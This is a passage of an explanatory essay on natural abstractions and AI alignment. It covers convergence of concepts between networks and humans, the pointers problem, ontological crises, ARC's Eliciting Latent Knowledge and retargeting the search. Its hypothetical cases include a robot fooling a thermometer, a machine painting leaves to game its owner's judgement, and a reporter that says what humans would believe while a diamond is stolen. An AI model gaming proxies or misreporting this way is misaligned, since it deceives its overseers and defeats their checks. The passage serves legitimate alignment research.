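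The second and third steps are the hard ones. Wentworth said in the essay that he didn't yet know what form the output should take. One reader objected that even if a network has learned the natural abstractions, it might store them in a form no easier to read than the original data. Wentworth replied that his mathematics suggests the form will be fairly convenient, but he didn't know how to match the variables in the mathematics to parts of a network.

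His early experiments had mixed results. He first tried to compare everything that two networks had learned by making tiny changes to their training data. When he tested a simple version on a network that recognises handwritten digits, a handful of images that it got wrong or barely got right dominated the results, and the effect he was looking for contributed little. He then had two image-generating networks produce nearly the same picture and checked how each could alter it slightly. The possible alterations were roughly the same for both. He also found that distant parts of a picture depended on the same few internal settings and otherwise varied almost independently, as the theory of natural latents would suggest. He describes this as rough testing and says it didn't reveal much about the insides of the networks. Two networks trained on the same pictures might well produce similar variations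 even if they worked in completely different ways.

### How the thermometer improved

In the history of thermometers that the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), neither the instrument nor the theory simply came first.

People were using thermometers by the seventeenth century, long before anyone had a satisfactory theory of heat, but thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers are all marked 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26 when the mercury one reads 50. At most one of these liquids can expand evenly with temperature. To find out which, if any, you would need to know the true temperature, and you could only measure that with a thermometer you already trusted.

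In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress without a theory by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when the air in them had different densities, so he preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used Regnault's data when he developed a definition of temperature based on the theory of heat engines. Experimenters then used the theory to make small corrections to the air thermometer. Chang calls this kind of process epistemic iteration. Each stage starts from an imperfect standard and ends with a better one, which may correct the first.

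Regnault did assume that an object has only one temperature at a time, which supports Wentworth's claim that an instrument needs a regularity behind it. But Regnault didn't have to explain the regularity before using it, and his measurements helped others explain it. Wentworth partly accepts this for his own instrument, the pragmascope. He expects to learn a lot from experiments on networks and thinks a working pragmascope would largely settle whether different minds converge. The history therefore counts against the idea that we must finish a theory of abstraction before we can measure abstractions usefully.

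Interpretability researchers could apply Regnault's test now by checking whether methods built on different assumptions find the same concepts in a network. They would have to watch for errors that the methods share, since two detectors trained on the same faulty labels will agree. Tree counters have an advantage because they can always check their counts on the ground.

The history is less reassuring about unfamiliar conditions. In the 1780s, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces too hot for mercury thermometers by how much small pieces of clay shrank. His scale put the melting point of silver at about 2,600°C, but it is actually 962°C. The clay pieces were useful for comparing kilns, but his conversion to ordinary degrees was badly wrong, and scientists needed other instruments to discover the mistake. They had decades to find such errors and could tolerate them in the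 meantime. Wentworth worries that with AI, people might have to catch some errors the first time.

Thermometers also had no one trying to manipulate their readings. A robot rewarded for keeping a room's thermometer at 20°C can hold a lamp next to the thermometer and leave the room cold. The reading is correct, because the thermometer's bulb is at 20°C, so a better theory of temperature wouldn't help. The robot's instructions refer to the bulb's temperature, but its owner wanted a warm room.

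## Whether a machine's concept of a tree matches a human's

When a garden owner tells a robot to look after the trees, the instruction works only if the robot's concept of a tree is close enough to the owner's. Trees are a useful test case for Wentworth's questions about world models and translation, because nearly everyone finds the concept easy even though it has no exact definition.

### One tree and trees in general

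The word "tree" can refer to a particular tree, such as the oak by the gate, or to trees in general. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* argues, using balls as its example, that both kinds of concept are latent variables. A person sees patches of colour, feels some pressure, and infers a particular ball that would explain them. The concept of balls in general is further from the senses. It consists of approximate facts about balls, for example that they are mostly round and tend to bounce.

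Photographs of the oak taken on different days could be the parts of the system. The oak's shape and position explain most of what the photographs have in common, and any clear photograph is enough to work them out, so they come close to being a natural latent.

For the category "tree", the parts are individual trees. Mediation means that someone who already knows the general facts about trees, such as how tall they grow and how they branch, learns little about one tree by studying an unrelated one. Redundancy requires that people be able to work out those general facts from only some of the trees. One tree isn't enough, just as one roll doesn't reveal a die's bias, but any few thousand trees might be.

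This assumes that somebody has already sorted the trees from everything else. In *A summary of condensation*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) give an example in which the categories are derived from the data. It has 36 points on a plane, which could be the heights and crown widths of 36 plants. The points fall into four clusters of roughly the same shape, and the clusters form two groups. The best description records the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the common shape, and treats the remaining variation as noise. This description works well because one or two points from a cluster are enough to locate its centre fairly accurately. If the clusters overlapped heavily, different observers might reasonably divide the points in different ways. Even in this example, someone had to choose which two properties to measure.

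### A list of concepts to try

*A Test Suite for Concepts* complains that Wentworth and Lorell illustrate their theory with gases, dogs and biased coins but hardly ever with anything like friendship. It proposes a standard set of examples on which to try each new piece of mathematics, as programmers run a set of tests on new code. The list covers only nouns, and runs roughly from easy to hard:

- a sealed volume of gas
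- a particular ball called Bluey, and balls in general
- oranges
- a particular dog called Fido, and dogs in general
- monogamy
- consciousness

*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* uses oranges as an example partly because they belong to more than one category. They are fruit, but they also roll and fly through the air in one piece, as balls do. Many things that aren't balls do this too, so storing the fact separately for each would be wasteful. The paper leaves open whether the world favours one way of sharing such facts among concepts or every mind does it differently.

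Readers suggested harder cases. One doubts that "chair" is a natural abstraction, because stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another proposes "honesty". Ant traps deceive ants into carrying poison home, but few people would call the person who sets one dishonest, perhaps because people don't communicate with ants. This reader worries that a superintelligent AI might regard people the way people regard ants. A third points out that laying an ambush in war seems different from waving a white flag and then attacking, though both deceive the enemy. Calling behaviour honest also implies that it is good, so two people who agree about every fact of a case may still disagree about whether to apply the word.

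### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, deals with how to share facts among concepts. Abram Demski's introduction, *Condensation*, explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so that material should go in a separate notebook tagged with both subjects. Otherwise the clerk would have to fetch it twice for a visitor who asks about both.

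Ordinary compression, by contrast, makes the whole record as short as possible, but a reader may have to decompress all of it to answer any question about it.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small example. A fair coin sets the topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random from that topic's two options, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. Each word contains two bits of information, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. The table compares three ways of storing the words, with all figures in bits.

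| Question | Least possible | Each word stored whole | Topic stored once, tagged with all three words | Topic tagged only with words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is word 1? | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| What are words 1 and 2? | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| What are words 2 and 3? | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| What are all three? | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the system that tags the topic with all three words reaches the minimum for every question. The last system identifies the right concept but is wrong about which words it concerns, so the clerk sometimes reads the topic twice.

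Eisenstat proves that if two systems both reach the minimum for every question, then for any set of words, the notebooks relevant to every word in the set contain the same information in both systems. For example, the notebooks relevant to both word 1 and word 2 must contain the topic and nothing else in each system.

Individual notebooks needn't match. One system's notebook for word 1 might distinguish "cat or hammer" from "dog or saw", while the other's might distinguish "cat or saw" from "dog or hammer". Someone who read only the first notebook would learn nothing about the second. But either notebook, combined with the topic, identifies the word.

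Some data have no perfect condensation. Suppose there are three switches. The first two are set at random, and the third is on when exactly one of the others is. Any single switch contains one bit, any two contain two bits, and all three still contain only two. If a clerk can answer every question about two switches by reading two bits, no notebook can belong to just one switch, because the clerk would not read it when asked about the other two, which already contain all the information. So all the information has to be in notebooks that two or three switches share. The notebooks shared by two switches would then have to hold three bits in total, and the notebook shared by all three would have to hold minus one bit, which is impossible.

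Perfection is also rare in practice, because people must be able to work out each shared concept from any single thing it applies to. Eisenstat has a second theorem for systems that come close. *Research directions in condensation* describes, without proofs, what should follow from it. If the concepts in both systems apply to different enough sets of things, they match one to one. If not, a small group of concepts in one system determines each concept in the other.

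In one of his examples, a picture of a tree, one latent variable gives the rough shape of the whole tree and others give the details of each branch. If the branches are much smaller than the tree, an observer can work out the overall shape without looking at any particular branch, and the two levels stay separate. If a branch is nearly as big as the tree, information about the branch and the whole gets mixed up. Two good descriptions might then divide the tree at different places and still determine each other a few pieces at a time.

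Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensation. Demski says Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and would prefer one that lets minds share concepts without requiring a single correct way to represent things. But Demski notes that the mathematics does single out a correct set of concepts whenever its conditions hold.

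The theory ignores how long the clerk takes to work out an answer, and it assumes that visitors ask several questions at once, which Demski finds hard to justify except by the results. It provides no method for finding a good set of notebooks. Like the theorems about natural latents, it compares two descriptions of the same variables with the same probabilities. But people and networks usually learn from different data, so experiments are needed to find out whether their concepts agree.

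### Measuring whether networks agree

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their measure compares neighbours. For each of $n$ items, find the $k$ items that network $A$ represents as most similar to it, and call this set $N_A(i)$. Do the same for network $B$. The score is the average overlap:

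$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

One study compared a network that sees only images with one that reads only text by giving the first network pictures from Wikipedia and the second their captions. An oak, for example, scores 1 if its ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks.

Better language models tended to match vision models more closely, but the scores reached only 0.16. At that score, the two networks share about 16% of each picture's ten nearest neighbours on average, compared with about 1% by chance among 1,024 pictures. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another.

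They also have a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. Under fairly mild conditions, the best such network represents observations $a$ and $b$ as vectors that satisfy

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability of finding them together and $c$ is a constant. If trees and birds occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is $\log 4$. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one caption. Pictures of trees and birds then occur together exactly as often as captions about them, so a network trained on either should learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues found something like this with colours. Which colours appear together in images, and which colour words appear together in text, lead to roughly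 the same arrangement, and it resembles the way people perceive colours.

The weak point is the assumption that each event has one picture and one caption. The caption "an oak in a field" fits many photographs, and a photograph of an oak contains details that no caption mentions. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that two networks can agree only as far as their inputs share information.

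### Agreement about broad categories

Some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two distortions. Several popular measures give higher scores to networks with more numbers in each layer, even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers allow 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to score well by chance.

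To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled the items so that each picture went with the wrong caption, recalculated the score each time, and checked how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared from measures that compare whole representations. Different networks still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances.

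Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the agreement about neighbours extends to fine detail. In a set of 1,024 pictures, an oak's nearest neighbour may be a birch only because there isn't another oak. With millions of pictures, closer matches are available, and the networks' matches can differ. In their example, a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour is another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make.

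Enlarging the set from 1,024 items to 15 million lowered the score for ten neighbours from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks that both used images, or both used text, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so size alone doesn't explain the drop. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, the score stayed about the same. This suggests that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the members of each differently.

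They also tested 55 models to see whether newer language models continue the upward trend. The trend partly continued on two measures of language prediction and common sense, but levelled off on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Longer captions increased agreement between image and text models only up to about 100–250 words. Beyond that length, the agreement was still lower than between two image models, so missing detail in the captions doesn't fully explain the gap.

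The degree of convergence depends on how agreement is defined. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that, in one case involving the LLaMA-1 language models, correcting for chance changed a trend from 0.68 to −0.85. It proposes that researchers state which of many criteria a pair of models meets, instead of asking whether the models agree. Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text probably both place oaks nearer to birches than to cars, but they may differ in which oaks they place closest together.

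### Comparing networks with people

Psychologists can collect the same kind of similarity judgement from people. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) uses three objects instead of two because the third supplies a context. A tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, milk may go with the wine instead, because both are drinks.

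The THINGS database contains 4.7 million such judgements by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). These cover less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible sets of three objects, so researchers fit a model to the judgements to predict the rest.

Changde Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the odd-one-out task to AI models and collected another 4.7 million judgements. They found that 66 dimensions were enough to summarise each model's choices. Many had an obvious meaning, and the objects formed clusters similar to those in human judgements. But the task mostly uses ordinary objects, and when three are chosen at random, broad category is often enough to pick the odd one out.

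Language models match human concepts less well in finer comparisons. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models with people using classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models grouped the items much as people do, but their representations only weakly reflected how typical people consider each item to be of its category. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

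Shani and colleagues also scored the categories jointly on how much information they discard and how different the members of each category are from one another. By this standard, the models' categories were more efficient than human ones. People may keep distinctions that look statistically inefficient because they need them for acting, explaining or talking. If so, a theory that identifies the most efficient concepts may describe the models better than it describes people.

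### Shared world or shared data

Even perfect agreement between people and language models would be weaker evidence for natural abstractions than it seems. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out that language models have mostly observed text that people wrote, not the physical world. The models therefore learned names for things that people had already chosen to name. Photographs also reflect human choices, since people usually point a camera at things they already regard as objects. Huh and colleagues add that many researchers deliberately try to make AI systems think like people.

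*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that models may converge on the structure that generates their observations without converging on a single underlying reality. If people's habits help generate those observations, the models will learn the habits too.

A better test would use minds that didn't get their categories from us. One reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* mentions studies in which dogs sorted objects more by size and texture, while people relied more on shape. Dogs share our houses and many of our senses, so this is weak evidence against the idea that capable minds in the same surroundings will converge on the same concepts. A defender of that idea could reply that dogs have less need for general-purpose concepts. Researchers could also train networks on measurements that nobody selected with objects in mind, such as continuous recordings from sensors in a forest,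 and check whether the networks develop something like the concept "tree".

### The units inside a network

Researchers must find a network's concept of a tree in its activations before they can compare it in detail with a human's. Single neurons are poor candidates for the concept because many respond to several unrelated things.

A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations. Suppose a network has only two neurons, and a tree produces the activations (1, 0), a car (0, 1) and a cat (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron then responds to both trees and cats. The network can usually distinguish concepts as long as few of them occur at once.

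A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo this mixing. It is a small network that learns a long list of directions $d_i$, called features, and rebuilds each set of activations $x$ from a few of them. In a common version, training minimises

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where $f_i \ge 0$ is the strength of feature $i$. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises using many features. Given the activations (0.7, 0.7), the autoencoder could report a tree and a car, each with strength 0.7, for a total of 1.4. Or it could report one cat with strength 1. Both are accurate, so it reports the cat. If the picture really showed a faint tree and a faint car, it would be wrong.

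Researchers hoped this method would reveal a network's own basic concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues show that the features an autoencoder finds depend on how many it is allowed to use. Larger autoencoders found some features with information the smaller ones had missed, so the smaller lists were incomplete. But many features in the larger lists were themselves combinations, such as a feature for Einstein that broke down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

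Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose then kept the size fixed and changed only the random numbers that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), they report training two autoencoders, each with about 131,000 features, on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B. The two shared only 30% of their features. Features varied less between training runs with an older autoencoder design than with the newer one. Paulo and Belrose see the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the concepts the model really uses.

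Kirchner's experiments suggest one reason for this. He gave a language model five random words and then repeated the first, so the model had to remember which of 50 possible words came first. The sparse autoencoder produced features such as "the first word is *gym*", each inactive for the other 49 words. An older method, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and produced coarse features that were each active for about a fifth of the words. Four of the narrow features can contain at most 0.57 bits about the word, and four of the coarse ones up to 2.9 bits, so the older method got the better condensation score. When the data instead consisted of rare yes-or-no facts, the sparse autoencoder scored better, so each method did best when the concepts had the form it assumes.

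Wentworth's maxim that we don't get to choose the ontology fits these results well. Anyone who sets the length of a sparse autoencoder's list and the penalty for using it has partly decided what counts as a concept. But the results could mean either that the network has natural units that sparse autoencoders fail to find, or that it has no single set of natural units.

Researchers could use condensation to investigate this. Eisenstat's weaker result allows two good descriptions to use different concepts, provided that a few concepts in one determine each concept in the other. Researchers could check whether a few features in one of Paulo and Belrose's lists determine a feature that appears only in the other. The number has to be small because any list that rebuilds the activations accurately will, taken as a whole, determine every feature in the other list. Kirchner suggested a similar test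 with two autoencoders but had not carried it out.

### How close a match has to be

For some purposes, a machine's concept only has to agree with ours on average. If someone uses a network to find photographs of trees, a few missed palms do little harm. The comparisons with human judgements suggest that machines' concepts agree with ours this well, at least for common objects.

If the garden's owner forbids the robot to cut down trees, they need to agree on whether a sapling, a tall shrub or a dead trunk counts as a tree. Models seem least reliable on these borderline cases, given how poorly they judge typicality. People disagree about them too, so there may be no single human concept for the machine to match exactly. It might be enough for the robot to recognise a doubtful case and ask.

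Optimisation requires an even closer match between the two concepts, as with payments for trees. Suppose a robot's concept of a healthy tree differs from its owner's on one in a million possible plants. A test of 10,000 random plants would have a 99% chance of revealing no difference. But a robot that considers a billion designs will come across about a thousand on which the concepts differ, and if it rates some of those above every real tree, it will grow one of them.

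The theorems about natural latents and condensation wouldn't rule this out, because they measure error as an average number of bits. Someone who knew whether the robot calls each plant a tree would have at most about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty left about whether the owner does. The two concepts are almost identical by that measure, but the robot could still fill the garden with things the owner wouldn't call trees.

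## Telling a machine to protect a diamond

Even if a robot's concept of a tree exactly matched its owner's, it would still need a goal that refers to the actual trees in the garden. Diamond is a simpler example because people largely agree on what it is. It is carbon in which each atom, except at the surface, bonds to four others in a repeating lattice. In a well-known thought experiment in alignment, the problem is how to build a machine that makes as much diamond as possible.

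One could reward the machine whenever a sensor detects diamond, but a capable machine might find it easier to fool the sensor than to protect the diamond. Another option is to write the goal in terms of the machine's model of the world. If the model consists of balls labelled by element, a programmer can tell the machine to count the carbon balls with four carbon neighbours. But if the machine then learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and adopts a new model without balls, the original goal no longer refers to anything in the model. A chemist would look for atoms with six protons, but the goal wasn't written in terms of protons. And if the machine learned its model from data, the programmer may never have known which numbers in the model stood for carbon.

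### Wanting the tree itself to be healthy

Wentworth described the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Most things people value, like the health of the gardener's tree, are latent variables in their own models of the world.

Write $Z$ for the tree's health, which is a variable in her model, $u(Z)$ for how much she values each state of health, and $O$ for what she sees. After looking at the tree, she estimates its value as

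$$\hat u(O) = E_{\text{gardener}}[u(Z) \mid O].$$

A machine can easily raise this estimate, because it can change what she sees. She would rather it raised $u(Z)$, but $Z$ belongs to her model, and the machine predicts the world with variables $W$ of its own. It needs a function $\phi$ that translates its variables into hers. It could then choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$E_{\text{machine}}[u(\phi(W)) \mid a].$$

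The pointers problem is to say which $\phi$ is correct, and whether there is one at all.

Here is an invented case. The gardener gives the tree a 50% chance of being healthy. She expects green leaves on 95% of healthy trees and 10% of dying ones, so green leaves raise her estimate to 90% and brown leaves lower it to 5%. The machine can water the tree or paint its leaves:

| Action | Chance that the tree is healthy | Chance that she sees green leaves | Her average estimate |
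|---|---|---|---|
| Water the tree | 80% | 78% | 72% |
| Paint the leaves | 30% | 100% | 90% |

A machine that maximises her estimate will reach for the paint.

Wentworth argues that describing the possible actions to her and letting her rank them works only if she can foresee all the consequences, has an accurate model and can fit the actions into it. Someone who lived before modern biology couldn't have judged a plan that involved genetic engineering. Watching her behaviour has limits too, because it depends on what she believes and doesn't show how much she values things she can't affect, such as the happiness of strangers she will never meet.

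Sometimes no correct $\phi$ exists. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, but there may be no ghosts. Wentworth is more hopeful about trees, because examining one tree reveals something about others, and that pattern is as useful for prediction to an alien or a machine as it is to people. Still, a machine that uses a human's model to help them will make bad predictions wherever the human is mistaken, and if it uses its own model instead, the things the human values may not be defined in it.

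### Carrying a goal into a new model

A machine that replaces its own model has the same trouble with a goal defined in terms of the old one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis and suggests a way to resolve it.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility function assigns 1 to being in cell 4, the right-hand end, and 0 to everything else. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

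De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from the new model to the old one. The agent can then evaluate a new state by translating it into old states and averaging their utilities. To judge the map, he adds a second one, $\psi$, that goes from old to new. The two maps are good if either model can simulate the other. For instance, an agent in new cell 2 that steps right ends up in new cell 3. It should get roughly the same answer if it translates its position into the old model, predicts the step there and translates the result back. His program adjusts the maps to make this quantity small:

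$$\sum_x \Big[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi)\Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi).$$

Here $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ are the old and new models' predictions of where action $x$ leads, $A_0$ and $A_1$ are their predictions of what the agent sees, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all states.

The second row of this table shows the map from the best of ten runs. The last two rows show the result of applying that map to de Blanc's goal and to a different goal.

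| Cell in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching cell in the old corridor | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent walks to the right-hand end, as most people would want. But the maps are far from perfect. In the test with new cell 2, the translated prediction assigns only a 28% probability to the correct cell and 72% to the cell beyond it.

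The method becomes arbitrary with the other goal, old cell 3. A programmer who chose that cell might have wanted the agent to stand next to the right-hand end, or two steps from the left-hand end. In the old corridor both descriptions fit cell 3, but in the new one the first fits cell 4 and the second fits cell 3. The method ranks cell 4 higher, but the old utility function doesn't show which description the programmer had in mind.

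The formula also gives every state equal weight, so an error about a cell the agent never enters counts as much as an error about one it uses constantly. Different runs can get stuck on different maps. The method always produces some map, even if the agent's old model was full of things that don't exist. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It is too slow for large models, and he leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change.

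In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth expects a theory of abstraction to do better, because natural abstractions should be stable when the model underneath them changes. Diamond is a good candidate, since the lattice is there whether its atoms are balls or something stranger. But the theorem about translating natural latents applies only when both models assign the same probabilities to what an observer might see. The corridor models don't meet this condition, because the old one predicts that an agent at the left-hand end needs three steps to reach the other end, and the new one predicts four. Machines usually change models because the new one predicts better, so the theorem in its exact form doesn't cover the typical change of model.

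### The diamond in the vault

The best-known version of the problem, which involves guarding a diamond instead of making one, comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit. The paper describes a hypothetical AI that operates a vault's locks, alarms and other machinery. Part of the AI is a *predictor*, which takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and the AI carries out the plan with the best-looking footage.

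Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or point the camera at a photograph, and the footage would still look perfect. But the predictor had to work out what would happen in order to predict the footage, so its calculations may contain the information that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

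People can train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well on those cases. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

| What happens | Does it occur in training? | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
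|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | It is there | It is there |
| A thief carries it off in full view | Yes | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief leaves a fake that no viewer could detect | No | It is gone | It is there |

Adding more cases of the same sort doesn't help, because the labels come from people. The human simulator, a reporter that predicts what people believe, matches the labels whether they are right or wrong. When they are wrong, it scores better than the translator.

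### Repairs and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a conceivable case in which it produces the wrong reporter. Even one unlikely case defeats the method, because the researchers want something that will still work on systems far more capable than today's.

Suppose the person who plans a trick also labels it. The vault's software might have a hundred flaws, and the planner exploits one that a viewer wouldn't think to check. A reporter that simulates the viewer then answers incorrectly, and training penalizes it. But a reporter could instead simulate a more thorough person who checks all hundred flaws. It would pass training and still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody has discovered.

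AI assistants might teach people the missing physics. But training a network to predict something may take much less computation than training one that can also explain it, so the predictor could continue to rely on physics that people have not yet learned. People might instead adopt whichever model predicts best, but that model may have no variable for "diamond", and they would again have to work out which of its parts correspond to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this problem *ontology identification*.

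Another way to favour the translator is to penalise complicated reporters, but this fails if the predictor is large enough. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only the definitions of a few concepts. Those definitions get longer if the predictor represents the world atom by atom, or in finer detail still, while the simulator stays the same size and eventually becomes the simpler of the two.

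A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so one could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by basing its answers on some hidden fact other than the diamond's safety, such as whether the thief was left-handed.

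A theory of abstraction would be most directly relevant to ontology identification. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC assumes that the human's model and the predictor's both reflect an underlying reality and that a map between them exists. Theorems about natural latents could show when that assumption holds. But in 2021 Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether ontology identification made up 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%. They expected other problems from predictors that learn to pursue their own goals.

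### Where the vault problem stands in 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, then moved to an approach that tries to avoid translating the machine's concepts. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests asking whether the diamond appears on camera *for the normal reason*. Normally, the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a fake, the image stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. An inspector who had an explanation of the predictor's usual behaviour could notice that it no longer applied, even without knowing which activations represent "diamond".

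This test would detect even a replica that matched the diamond atom for atom, which matters to someone who wants her grandmother's diamond and not just one like it. A definition based on the lattice would not distinguish the two.

In one of the small trials ARC proposes, a network predicts the readings of two sensors on a 100-by-100 grid in the Game of Life. During training, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has set off both. The method should then raise an alarm when two separate gliders happen to set them off with the same timing.

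The approach avoids the need for one missing theory but depends on another, since nobody has an adequate definition of an explanation for a network's behaviour, or an efficient way to find one. It would also need to avoid raising the alarm at harmless changes it hasn't seen before, such as a new lamp in the vault.

In 2026, ARC was still pursuing explanations of this kind. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He is fairly confident that every behaviour of a network has a good explanation, but he thinks finding that explanation is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network to behave that way. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

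Others have worked on making the problem precise or testing partial solutions. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal diagrams to define honesty about variables that people can't see. They warn that an agent may naturally learn to give answers people would judge true instead of the ones it believes.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model on judgements of varying quality, each labelled with how good the oversight was, and then asking the model to act as it would under an ideal evaluator. The idea is sensible, but ARC's breaker would respond that the model might learn to satisfy a very thorough human, who can still be fooled.

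*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests ways of getting true answers from a model without labels, or with labels only for easy questions. All of them did worse when some other property of the text stood out more than its truth. Combining several predictors helped only partly. The methods may have looked better in earlier tests than they should have, because those tests used idealised data.

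*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging. It infers a model's underlying belief from many of its responses, then checks how much one direct question reveals. For the best models, a single stated probability gives over 90% of the predictive performance of the full inference. This shows that a model's answers are consistent with each other, but a human simulator could also answer consistently. Anthropic still lists eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

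### Retargeting the search

Suppose researchers could find the AI's concept of the diamond without training a reporter. Wentworth's preferred plan is then to make that concept the AI's goal, which he calls *retargeting the search*. It has three steps, and each one assumes a good deal:

1. **Find the search.** The AI must contain a general-purpose planning process that accepts a goal as an input. The Sokoban network makes plans, but nobody has found a place in it where one could put a different goal.
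2. **Find the concept.** The AI must have a concept of the diamond that stays close to the human one even in the strange situations a powerful planner might create. Researchers must also be able to pick it out. As a baseline, Wentworth considers a method called ROME, which edits small components of a network's weights, and he objects that these components turn out to mix several concepts.
3. **Connect them.** The search must accept the concept in the form in which the network stores it, and the rest of the AI must not undo the change or pursue goals that bypass the search.

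A theory of abstraction would mainly help with finding the concept. *The Plan − 2023 Version* says that if general-purpose search turns out to be common in trained systems, the theorem Wentworth hopes for would remove the main obstacle to the plan. If such search is uncommon, he thinks the theorem would still make interpretability much more powerful.

Even with a perfect concept of the diamond, it is easy to connect that concept to the AI's goal incorrectly. Suppose a certain activation is high when the AI believes that the diamond is in the vault, and engineers set the goal to "make this activation high". The AI could achieve that by deceiving itself, for example by arranging for its future sensors to see a fake. This is the gardener's problem with her tree, now inside the AI. The engineers need the AI to use its *present* model to predict where the diamond will be under each plan, and to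 choose a plan based on that prediction.

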